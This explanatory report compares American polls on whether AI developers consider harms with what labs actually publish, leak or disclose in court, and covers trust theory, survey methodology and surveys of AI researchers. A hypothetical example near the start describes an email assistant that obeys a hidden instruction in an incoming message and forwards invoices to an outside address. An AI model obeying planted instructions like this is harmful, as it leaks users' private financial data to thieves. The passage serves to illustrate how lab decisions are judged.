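# What the Public Believes AI Developers Consider About Harms, and What AI Labs Actually Do

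## What is being compared, and what counts as evidence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the people and companies that build AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Pollsters regularly ask whether developers take care to avoid harm, and many people say they doubt it. The harms include false information, lost jobs, new weapons and AI systems that nobody can control. The leading companies have published rules for handling dangerous models, tested models before release and withheld some of them. But leaked documents and court files also record harms that went unprevented even though someone inside the company had foreseen them.

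Comparing the public's belief with what AI labs do is hard because the belief is ambiguous. "AI developers" can mean several groups of people, and "they consider the harms" can mean several things, some of which can be true of a company while others are false.

### Who the developers are

Most AI scientists work at universities or publish with people who do. There are tens of thousands of them, and hardly any have had a say in whether a commercial model goes on sale. Surveys of "AI researchers" or "AI experts" mainly reach this group because pollsters tend to find respondents in the author lists of papers and conferences.

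Lab staff are a much smaller group. In AI, a lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that develops the most capable general-purpose models. Its employees train and test the models, and some work on safety full time. They may disagree with their employer, and the company is not obliged to act on their worries.

The last of the three is the company itself, meaning whoever has the authority to approve a release and overrule the other two, such as a chief executive, a board or a committee.

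Headlines often confuse what AI scientists think with what AI companies do. If most AI scientists in a survey say they worry about misuse, that gives no reason to think any company delayed anything. Likewise, if a company rushes out a bad product, that does not show that its engineers missed the problem, because they may have written a memo about it.

### Four claims inside one

"They consider the harms" contains at least four claims:

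1. **Foresight.** Somebody at the developer notices a possible harm before release.
2. **Weight.** The people who decide treat that harm as something that could change their decision.
3. **Action.** The developer changes the product, its safeguards or its release date as a result.
4. **Disclosure.** The developer tells outsiders what it found and what it did.

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to release an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. A month before launch, a tester sends it a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a particular address. The assistant obeys in 12 of 40 tries. The tester sends the launch team a written report, so the lab has foresight of the problem, documented with a date and a measured failure rate.

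The head of the product takes the memo seriously. The team discusses it for an hour at the launch meeting, and the engineers propose making the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. In trials the constant questions annoy people, and a third of them switch the assistant off. A competitor is about to launch something similar, and the product head decides to ship on the planned date and add the fix in the next version. The team gave the harm some weight but gave other concerns more. The lab fails on action, because it releases the assistant with the hole that the tester found. On disclosure, the launch document warns that the assistant "may act on untrusted content", which is true but of very little use to someone deciding whether to connect an inbox that contains bank statements.

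People can honestly disagree about whether the developers considered the harm because they mean different things by "considered." The tester says yes, meaning that the developers foresaw the harm, and can produce the memo. The product head also says yes, meaning that they weighed it, and remembers the hour they spent doing so. A user whose invoices went to a thief says obviously not, meaning that they didn't act on it.

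Other small changes to the story would make some of the claims true and others false. If the lab had added the confirmation step only because automatic replies used too much computing power, users would have been safe without any foresight on the lab's part. If it had fixed the hole and kept quiet about it, outsiders could not have told it from a lab that never looked. If it had published the figure of 12 in 40 and shipped anyway, it would have been candid, but users would have been no safer.

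How much weight a company gave a harm is the hardest of these to establish from outside, because the weighing happens in meetings and in people's heads. The best available sign is what the company gave up, such as a launch date, a popular feature, or some revenue. But a lab that gave up nothing may still have weighed the risk honestly and correctly judged it small. Knowing about a risk and releasing the product anyway is also not enough to establish blame, since every car maker foresees crashes and still sells cars. Blame also depends on how bad the harm was, how likely it was, and what preventing it would have required.

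### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Pollsters mostly ask about trust, which is different from all four claims. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. The definition was meant for two specific parties inside an organisation, such as an employee and a manager. It fits a whole public and a company less exactly, but it describes the public's position fairly well, since nobody outside a lab can watch it make decisions.

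By the same definition, large numbers of users are weak evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with parties they do not trust when they have no alternative or when somebody else will punish cheating. For example, an office worker may use a chatbot every day because the employer requires it.

Trustworthiness is about the developer. As *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has it, trust is an attitude and trustworthiness a property, and either can exist without the other. Mayer and colleagues break trustworthiness into three factors:

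- **Ability** is skill in the relevant domain. Can the lab find the hole in the email assistant, and can it close it?
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. It includes matching deeds to words. A company openly and consistently devoted to profit at any cost would not qualify, unless the person doing the trusting is happy with that principle.

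These can vary separately. A respondent may think that a lab's engineers are brilliant and its owners are selfish, but a poll that offers only the word "trust" combines both opinions into one answer. The model also includes a factor unrelated to the lab, which is how readily a person trusts others in general. This matters most when people know little about whoever they are judging. Few members of the public know much about how labs work, so any trust figure presumably reflects, in part, how trusting the respondents are in general.

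In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the British Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that polls don't specify what people are being trusted to do. If a poll asked whether you trust primary school teachers, a sensible reply would be "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone could trust a lab to keep chat logs private but doubt that it would hold back a model worth billions.

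O'Neill also argues that trust is worth having only where it is deserved, so more trust is not always better. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him a great deal. People have to judge whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. A low trust figure for AI companies is therefore not enough to show a problem, because low trust is the correct response if the companies are careless.

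O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that surveys of generic attitudes are useful to campaigners and advertisers who want to change those attitudes, but offer almost nothing to a person trying to place trust well. In a later lecture, *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), she makes a narrow exception for consumer ratings, which can guide trust if a representative sample of people has rated a standardised product. A chatbot might come close to meeting that condition, but a lab's risk review, the internal process in which staff gather test results and decide whether a model may be released, does not, because almost no respondent has ever seen one.

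This seems right about conduct, but polls are still useful for measuring what people believe. Those beliefs also bear on legitimacy. A decision-maker has legitimacy when the people affected accept, or ought to accept, its right to decide. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates these two ideas. In the descriptive sense, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when people believe it is. In the normative sense, the authority must meet some standard of justification. That literature is about states, but *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) draws a related distinction for organisations, between actors that stakeholders perceive as meeting their expectations of proper conduct and actors that actually meet them.

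Polls bear directly on the descriptive kind, but they cannot settle the normative kind alone. Both kinds differ from trust. A person could consider a lab capable, well-meaning and honest, and still deny that any private company should decide whether a particular model is released.

### Reading a poll

A poll's reliability depends partly on how the pollster recruited its respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, typically because the pollster draws home addresses at random. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often for money. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the two. In the summer of 2021, the American polling organisation gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and found the opt-in samples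 about half as accurate. Pew's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) adds that opt-in errors are especially large for subgroups such as young adults, so when a poll reports a striking figure about young people and AI, it is worth checking how the pollster recruited them.

Online samples also have a newer weakness, which is that AI can now answer surveys. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that can fill in surveys like a person, and warned in an abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. So far there is little sign of AI answering surveys on a large scale. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 survey suppliers that flagged under 1% of about 4,800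 responses from 12 of them, and around 16% of 400 from the other, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near one half, that is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and about 12 with a subgroup of 70. The margin on the gap between two answers is roughly double the margin on either one, so if 49% of 1,000 respondents distrust AI companies and 45% trust them, the poll does not establish which group is larger.

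All of this covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not errors caused by people who refuse to take part, people the pollster could never reach, or badly written questions. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, when only 5% should have. Election pollsters also have to guess who will vote, so this result doesn't justify doubling the margin on every opinion poll. But election polls can be checked against results, while no count will ever reveal what share of the public "really" trusts AI companies, so a biased poll on that subject could go uncorrected for years.

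Wording can shift answers by far more than the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. After the 2008 election, 58% picked the economy from a list as the issue that decided their vote, while 35% named it unprompted. Question order also affects answers. Right after a question about President Bush, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% who weren't asked about him first. Answers to a question about trust in AI companies are likely to shift in a similar way if it follows three questions about job losses.

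Pew Research Center warns about two question formats. The first is "agree or disagree" items, which inflate agreement because some respondents, more often those with less education and less information, tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. The second is questions that ask about more than one thing. For example, "AI companies consider and prevent harm" combines foresight and action, so nobody can tell which one a "no" refers to.

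Last, it matters whether a survey offers a "don't know" option. Many pollsters leave it out, following old advice that it lets people avoid the effort of forming an opinion. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested this practice by asking 4,810 American adults from an online panel about eight policies. They offered a "don't know" option to one randomly chosen group and withheld it from the other. The balance of opinion shifted on some issues, generally by one to three points, and mainly on obscure issues and among poorly informed people. They suggest that people with no opinion guess when they have to pick a side. One respondent who had to choose on the estate tax wrote in to call the answer "forced and therefore invalid".

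None of the eight policies concerned AI, but whether a lab tests its models for help with biological weapons is surely closer to the estate tax than to abortion, because few people have had reason to learn about it. For many respondents "don't know" would be the accurate answer, and a poll that doesn't offer it will record some ignorance as belief. Online polls make this worse, since experiments cited by Pew Research Center indicate that people skip questions much less often on a screen than with an interviewer.

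### What outsiders can see of a lab

The evidence about what labs do has its own sampling problem, because it isn't a random sample. Outsiders learn about labs' practices mainly from what companies publish, what insiders leak and what courts make public.

Companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, and system cards, which accompany a model and report its tests and risks. The company chooses what to include in both. These documents are good evidence of what a lab has committed itself to, and fair evidence that the tests it describes took place, because employees who knew otherwise could expose a lie. They are much weaker evidence of how much weight the lab gives to harms, and a longer document doesn't show that it gives them more. O'Neill recalls a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than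 delivering the baby, and argues that systems of accountability can pull people away from the work they are meant to vouch for. She puts more trust in a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to her. By that standard, a promise that would seriously harm a lab if broken is better evidence than a long report that puts the lab at no risk.

Leaks are skewed the other way, toward documents that make the company look bad. Somebody with a grievance or a bad conscience chooses what to leak, and a journalist then chooses what to report from that. Journalists are less likely to report on a meeting where staff found a problem and fixed it. Court files become available only after somebody has suffered harm, sued, and kept the case alive until the company must hand over its records. The plaintiff's lawyers then quote the worst emails they can find,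 and by that time the product may be several versions out of date.

In the email assistant example, if the lab ships the product with the security hole and thieves use it, the tester's memo may appear in a lawsuit as proof that the company knew. If the lab adds the confirmation step, there is no theft or lawsuit, and no outsider sees the memo, even though the lab foresaw the same harm in both cases. A rival that never ran the test has no memo, so its files would look better in court than those of the lab that did.

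A single document can prove that one lab foresaw one harm by a certain date, but not how often labs foresee harms or act on them, because nobody outside knows how many problems staff found and fixed without announcing it. Combining documents that make labs look good with ones that make them look bad doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how biased either set is. A lab that has published nothing about a risk may have done nothing about it, or may have dealt with it and seen no reason to tell anyone.

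## What do people believe about AI developers' care and foresight?

The most detailed evidence is about AI scientists, not companies. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center regularly surveys a panel of randomly selected American adults. In February 2024 and February 2025, it asked them about "scientists working on artificial intelligence". *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared their answers with ratings of scientists in general.

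Respondents rated 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey reached 1,555 people in 2024 and 1,716 in 2025, but only about half of them rated AI scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023 - 2024* (2024) reports 779 for 2024. With that sample size and the centre's weighting, any single percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points.

### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

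Ten of the statements are favourable, such as "Scientists working on artificial intelligence are competent." The other three are criticisms: that AI scientists feel superior to others, that their science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones", and that they "do whatever it takes to get grants and publish", even if they have to cut corners. Walter and colleagues describe a score of 5 as strong agreement, so a low score on a criticism should reflect well on the scientists.

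In fact it is bad for them. In 2024, 4% of respondents strongly disagreed that AI scientists cut corners, 15% somewhat disagreed, 39% did neither, 30% somewhat agreed and 12% strongly agreed. If strong agreement counts as 5, the average is 0.04 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.39 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.12 × 5 = 3.31. If it counts as 1, the average is 2.69. The published average is 2.70, so the researchers must have flipped the scale for the criticisms. A higher number is therefore better for the scientists on all 13 statements. These are the averages for 2025, with the largest gaps first:

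| Statement | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Findings benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Create unintended consequences (flipped) | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Findings benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 |
| Give the public unbiased conclusions | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| Overcome human and political biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
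| Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Peer review catches their mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Cut corners (flipped) | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |
| Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| Feel superior to others (flipped) | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 |

Americans rated AI scientists worse on every statement, but the gap is small on statements about how carefully they do research. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center announced the 2024 results, it reported that people thought AI scientists were less likely than others to take responsibility for mistakes or act against fraud. Those differences are much smaller than the differences on trust and values, or on the benefits and consequences of AI science.

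This comparison does not mean that people consider AI scientists careful. In 2024, 43% agreed that they cut corners and only 19% disagreed. But 40% agreed about scientists in general too, so most of the suspicion seems to be about science as a career. The statement also concerns grants and publications. A lab would be more likely to cut corners to meet a launch date, for example by shortening a new model's testing, and someone who suspected that might not think of it when asked about grants.

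The statement on consequences produced a much bigger difference. In 2024, 59% agreed that AI science creates unintended consequences and 9% disagreed, while for science in general 37% agreed and 23% disagreed. For climate science, which is far more politically divisive, 40% agreed. When the centre later put the same statement to its panel about vaccine scientists, who have faced years of public attacks, 31% agreed (*ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists*, 2026). Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which probably inflates all four figures but can't explain why AI's is so much higher.

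The 59% who agreed may or may not think developers foresaw these consequences, because a consequence can be unintended but fully expected. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy, for example, knows that the patient's hair will probably fall out but doesn't intend it. Someone who thinks AI will put illustrators out of work might agree with the statement whether they think nobody at the labs expected this or everybody there did and carried on. The statement also combines two ideas, unintended consequences and new problems replacing old ones, so some respondents may have agreed with only half of it.

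The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* attributes the poor ratings to concern about AI scientists' "prudence", the researchers' own label for the three criticisms taken together. But only one of the three shows a large gap, and it concerns the effects of the science rather than the scientists' behavior. A respondent could believe that AI scientists are extremely careful and still agree that their work has unintended consequences, because powerful technologies usually do.

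### Competent, but on whose side?

In the same survey, only 28% of respondents in 2024 agreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 59% for scientists in general. Most of the rest chose "neither agree nor disagree" (45%) rather than disagreeing (27%). When asked whether AI scientists share their values, 51% chose the middle answer. The survey recorded almost no "don't know" answers, so some of the people who chose the middle answer may have had no opinion.

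Far more people viewed AI scientists' ability favourably, with 49% agreeing that they are competent and 11% disagreeing. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the public seems to doubt AI scientists' benevolence more than their ability.

In 2024, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,555 people how much they trusted various groups "to act in the best interest of people like you". Only 12% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI scientists, while 54% had little or none. The figures were 36% and 28% for scientists in general, and 5% and 63% for business leaders, so trust in AI scientists was much closer to trust in business leaders than to trust in scientists in general. AI scientists also did slightly worse than journalists and religious leaders.

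Many respondents may picture a technology company when they hear "scientists working on artificial intelligence", since much well-known AI research comes from companies, but nobody asked them whom they had in mind. The phrase covers both a university researcher who studies tumour detection and the chief scientist of a lab. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about what people think of any particular group of developers.

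Novelty is another possible explanation, because people often distrust a new technology at first and relax later. Walter and colleagues tested this by comparing the two years and found no significant change in the overall ratings of AI scientists. The average rating on unintended consequences moved only from 2.26 to 2.33. They conclude that the negativity is more than a passing panic. But a year is a short time to judge that, and AI changed a lot during it, so people may have been reacting to something new each time.

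### Expecting harm from AI itself

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison surveyed 2,519 American adults online and asked about unintended consequences in a way that distinguished bad ones from good ones (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). They call the sample nationally representative but don't describe any random selection, so its figures deserve a little less confidence than those from Annenberg's panel.

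In that survey, 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences, and 11% disagreed. But 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable unintended consequences. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of respondents must have expected both. Since those people expected unintended benefits too, their expectation of harm need not be an accusation against anyone. Respondents agreed more strongly about the harms, however, with 20% strongly agreeing that there will be harms and only 6% strongly agreeing that there will be benefits.

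This question is even less about developers than Annenberg's, since it mentions neither scientists nor companies. If a hospital misuses a diagnostic program or a student hands in a chatbot's essay, using AI has caused harm, but the developer may not have been careless. Respondents can predict such harms without having any view about what happens inside a lab.

People who expect AI to do some harm do not necessarily want the work to stop, because they may still think AI is worth having. In the Wisconsin survey, 61% supported research involving AI and 52% supported industry funding for it. About 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and almost 50% disagreed. Walter and colleagues found something similar when they studied support for federal funding of AI research. In 2025, believing that AI science is beneficial predicted support more strongly than believing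 that AI scientists are prudent (the standardised coefficients, which put both beliefs on a common scale, were 0.31 and 0.12).

Eom and colleagues also found that 48.6% of respondents considered AI mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1% considered it that risky for themselves. Many people who expect serious harm evidently don't expect to suffer much of it, so their own bad experiences probably don't explain their view. News coverage, public warnings and conversations with friends are likelier sources, though the survey does not show which matters most.

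### Confidence in companies

People mostly give negative answers when pollsters ask about companies. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from its own panel in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", the same share as in 2024.

"Develop and use" covers labs that train chatbots, banks that sort loan applications with somebody else's model, and supermarkets that set prices with an algorithm. A respondent with a grievance against an insurance company might say "no confidence" without having any opinion of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. "Responsibly" is just as broad, and could refer to noticing harms, preventing them or being honest about them, but also to paying artists, protecting personal data or using less electricity. The 41% of respondents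 outside the 59% were not all confident, because some gave other answers or none.

The total stayed the same because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in companies (Pew counts independents with the party they lean toward). By 2026, the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Confidence in the government changed even more. The share who doubted that it could regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Republicans had won the presidency in between, so AI companies' actions probably don't explain all of these changes.

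These results also suggest that people view AI scientists and AI companies differently. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated AI scientists higher than conservatives did, by 0.48 points on the five-point scale in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Pew found no meaningful difference between the parties in their views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans. This comparison is suggestive at best, because liberals and Democrats aren't identical groups and these were separate surveys in different years. Still, it is a reason not to treat a figure about scientists as if it were about companies.

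Meanwhile, the share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question's wording in between. Confidence in companies did not change. If using AI made people trust the companies behind it more, the effect was too small to notice or something else offset it.

A poll for Bentley University points the same way, but it covers businesses' use of AI, not its development. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, down slightly from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults aged 18 to 29, trust fell more, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This change may have very little to do with chatbot companies' safety testing. A recent graduate might distrust businesses' use of AI because an automated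 tool screened their job application, rather than because they worry that a new model could help somebody make a weapon.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, conducted in March 2026 by live interviewers using randomly dialled numbers. When asked whether businesses are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, 76% said no and 12% said yes. This question, too, was about businesses' use of AI, so it doesn't directly measure views on disclosure by AI developers, the last of the four claims about considering harm. Someone could consistently answer no because shops don't tell customers they are talking to a chatbot, while approving of the system cards that labs publish.

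The phrase "doing enough" may also lead people to answer no, since anybody could usually do more. In the same poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. It is safer to read the 76% as a widespread wish for more openness than as a finding that companies conceal what they know.

Polls on the speed of AI bear a little more directly on what developers ought to give up. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Pew got almost the same result in February, with 63%. Many people who think AI is moving too fast presumably want somebody to slow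 it down, and the labs are an obvious candidate. But they might still believe that every lab sees the dangers clearly and that none will slow down while its rivals keep going. Others might find the pace too fast because schools and employers can't keep up, which has little to do with what happens in a lab.

In an opinion article for *Time*, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) writes that a majority of American voters doubt that the heads of AI companies will make decisions for the good of society. Unlike the questions about "businesses", this claim specifies both the people voters distrust and what voters don't trust them to do. However, it still concerns these leaders' intentions, not whether they look for harms.

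All of these surveys are American. People elsewhere have different experiences of technology companies and of their own governments, and most of the best-known labs are foreign to them, so there is no good reason to assume their answers would be the same.

### Whose interests people think developers serve

Quinnipiac also asked whether the people or organisations leading AI's development represent respondents' interests. 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. This is a better question about developers than the one on transparency, because it clearly concerns development. However, it came late in the interview, after questions about whether AI will do more harm than good and whether businesses and the government are doing enough. As with Pew's question about President Bush, the earlier questions may have put some people in a critical mood.

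In the Wisconsin survey, 28.9% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, are "designed to operate with the public's best interest". About 42% disagreed, and the rest did neither. More respondents, 48.8%, agreed that these systems can produce reliable content. The Annenberg ratings of AI scientists show the same pattern, with much higher ratings for their competence than for their concern for people like the respondent.

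However, people can believe that a company is selfish without believing that it is careless. An airline wants to make money, and it maintains its planes partly because a crash would ruin it. Someone could see AI labs the same way and expect them to work hard to prevent a disaster they would be blamed for, but not to worry much about harms to other people that cost the company nothing, such as a slow loss of jobs in another industry. None of these polls separates the two kinds of harm. A poll that did would be useful, because a general suspicion of labs' motives has quite different implications for each.

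People distinguish between areas when a poll lets them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. In February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years and 16% expected a negative one. In June and July, 6% expected a positive effect on personal privacy and data security and 69% expected a negative one. These are predictions about the technology rather than measures of trust in its developers, but they suggest that O'Neill's complaint about polls applies here, since whether many people trust AI developers could reasonably depend on what the developers are being trusted to do.

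### How much people know about what developers do

Quinnipiac's results suggest that more people admit they don't know when the question gives them that option. Asked who leads AI development, 46% chose the offered answer "don't you know enough about it to say". Only 11% gave no opinion on whether businesses are transparent enough, a question for which the interviewer offered only the two sides. The questions also differ in subject, so the comparison isn't an experiment, and people may have firmer views about businesses. But it is hard to believe that so many people who can't say who leads AI development have formed a considered view of how open businesses are about AI.

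In a Quinnipiac poll, 69% of people who said they knew hardly anything about AI also said they didn't know enough to judge whether its leaders represent them, compared with 27% of those who said they knew a great deal. The oldest respondents, born between 1928 and 1945, were also especially likely to say this, at 76%.

In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 76% of respondents said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. This measures exposure to the topic in general, so it can include people who read about AI every day, in stories about jobs, share prices and homework, but have never read about what a lab does in the weeks before it releases a model.

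The same survey suggests that some people's opinions about AI are not settled. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of the respondents four months earlier. The correlation between their earlier and later answers was 0.64 on whether AI will be good or bad for the country, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. It was only 0.56 even for how much they had heard about AI. Some of the changes must reflect news and real changes of mind. But the national totals hardly moved, with 42% expecting a negative effect in the first survey and 39% in the second, so a fair number of people were probably choosing an answer on the spot.

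None of these surveys directly asks whether developers look for harms before releasing a model or give those harms any weight, and none measures what people know about the tests that labs run. A question about foresight would have to ask whether companies that develop the most capable models usually know about their products' serious dangers before the public does. A separate question about care could ask whether these companies delay or change a product when they find such a danger. Both questions would need to name one or two of these companies, so that respondents don't think of other businesses, such as supermarkets. Both would also need a "don't know" option, which a large share of respondents would probably choose.

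Without questions like these, a distrustful answer could mean either that respondents think developers are clever people who don't consider what might go wrong, or that respondents think developers know perfectly well and go ahead for the money. The second belief fits the surveys better, since respondents rate AI scientists' competence well above their trustworthiness and doubt that those leading AI's development are on their side. But that is an inference from questions about other things. It matters which belief is more common, because a lab's report on its tests for a danger would count strongly against the first belief, while someone who holds the second could see the same report as proof that the lab knew.

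## What harms do AI researchers themselves say they consider?

Surveys of AI researchers can partly test the belief that developers never think about what might go wrong. Researchers readily name harms when asked, and many of their worries match the public's. But checking a particular system for a harm takes more time than naming one, and requires some kind of method.

### What worries researchers most

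In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before a journal or conference has reviewed it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 completed replies. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

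One open-ended question asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. An answer could count in up to three categories, so the percentages for all 51 add up to about 137%. The table shows 16 of the categories and marks those the team classed as worries about AI's users or as "reflexive" worries about the technology itself or its makers.

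| Worry | Share of answers | The team's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Users |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Users |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | |
| Jobs | 7.1% | |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% | |
| Hype | 5.1% | Technology or makers |
| Bias | 4.5% | |
| Poor performance | 4.0% | Technology or makers |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% | Technology or makers |
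| "Black box" models | 3.8% | Technology or makers |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Users |
| Profit motives | 3.2% | Technology or makers |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Users |
| Training data | 1.1% | Technology or makers |

Existential risk, which covers human extinction and similar catastrophes, was the top worry for 3.4% of the researchers surveyed. O'Donovan and colleagues present this figure as a corrective to the attention the risk gets in the media and in policy. But the question asked for a single worry, so the table doesn't separate researchers who rank extinction second from those who think the idea is nonsense.

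The team also counted several related worries separately. Besides alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want), these were advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12%, slightly more than malicious use, but the true total is probably lower because some answers must fall into more than one category. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, makes a similar point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and adds that worry about existential risk was equally common in academia and industry.

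Researchers' expectations about AI seem to affect which harms they think of. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. Around 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2% of those who agreed). Some researchers may also rank the more extreme risks low because they haven't studied them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

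### Whether to blame users or makers

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of the four user categories. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a familiar way of thinking that treats the technology and its creators as neutral and only the uses as causing trouble. Researchers who think of harm as something users do may see little reason to change what they build.

However, the two groups are less distinct than they look. The team's example of an answer about malicious use includes "profit-hungry corporations" among the bad actors. The reflexive categories in the table also add up to as much as 21%, close to the users' share. Adding bias and complaints about technology companies (2.1%), which seem to belong with them, would raise the maximum to almost 28%. A worry about users can also imply a task for developers. If a researcher fears that criminals will use a model to write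 malicious software, that raises the question of whether the developer could make the model refuse.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues because developers of other technologies have often passed responsibility to users. But "people who create AI systems" could mean the respondents themselves or companies they have never worked for.

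AI scientists were less willing to accept responsibility when the question was about scientists. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed researchers at American institutions who had published AI papers. In March and April 2022, it asked them whether scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries. Their answers averaged 2.79 on a five-point scale, slightly toward disagreement. This survey and the UCL one used different samples and questions, and someone could consistently hold a company responsible for its chatbot without holding a mathematician responsible for a theorem. Still, the UCL result is weak evidence that researchers feel personally responsible for harm.

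### Similar fears, different hopes

The UCL team also gave researchers a list of possible harms from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Researchers and the public both chose misinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime as their top three. Tech Brew (2025) gives the researchers' figures as 77%, 65% and 59% respectively. Researchers put reduced social interaction fourth, while the public put worse customer service there.

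Two groups can agree more easily when they choose from a ready-made list. Although 77% of researchers ticked misinformation, under 9% named it when they had to write down their single greatest worry. The two groups recognise the same harms as plausible, but they might not rank them alike without a list.

Researchers and the British public disagree much more about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Under 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from many countries, but the UCL team found no large differences for those based in Britain.

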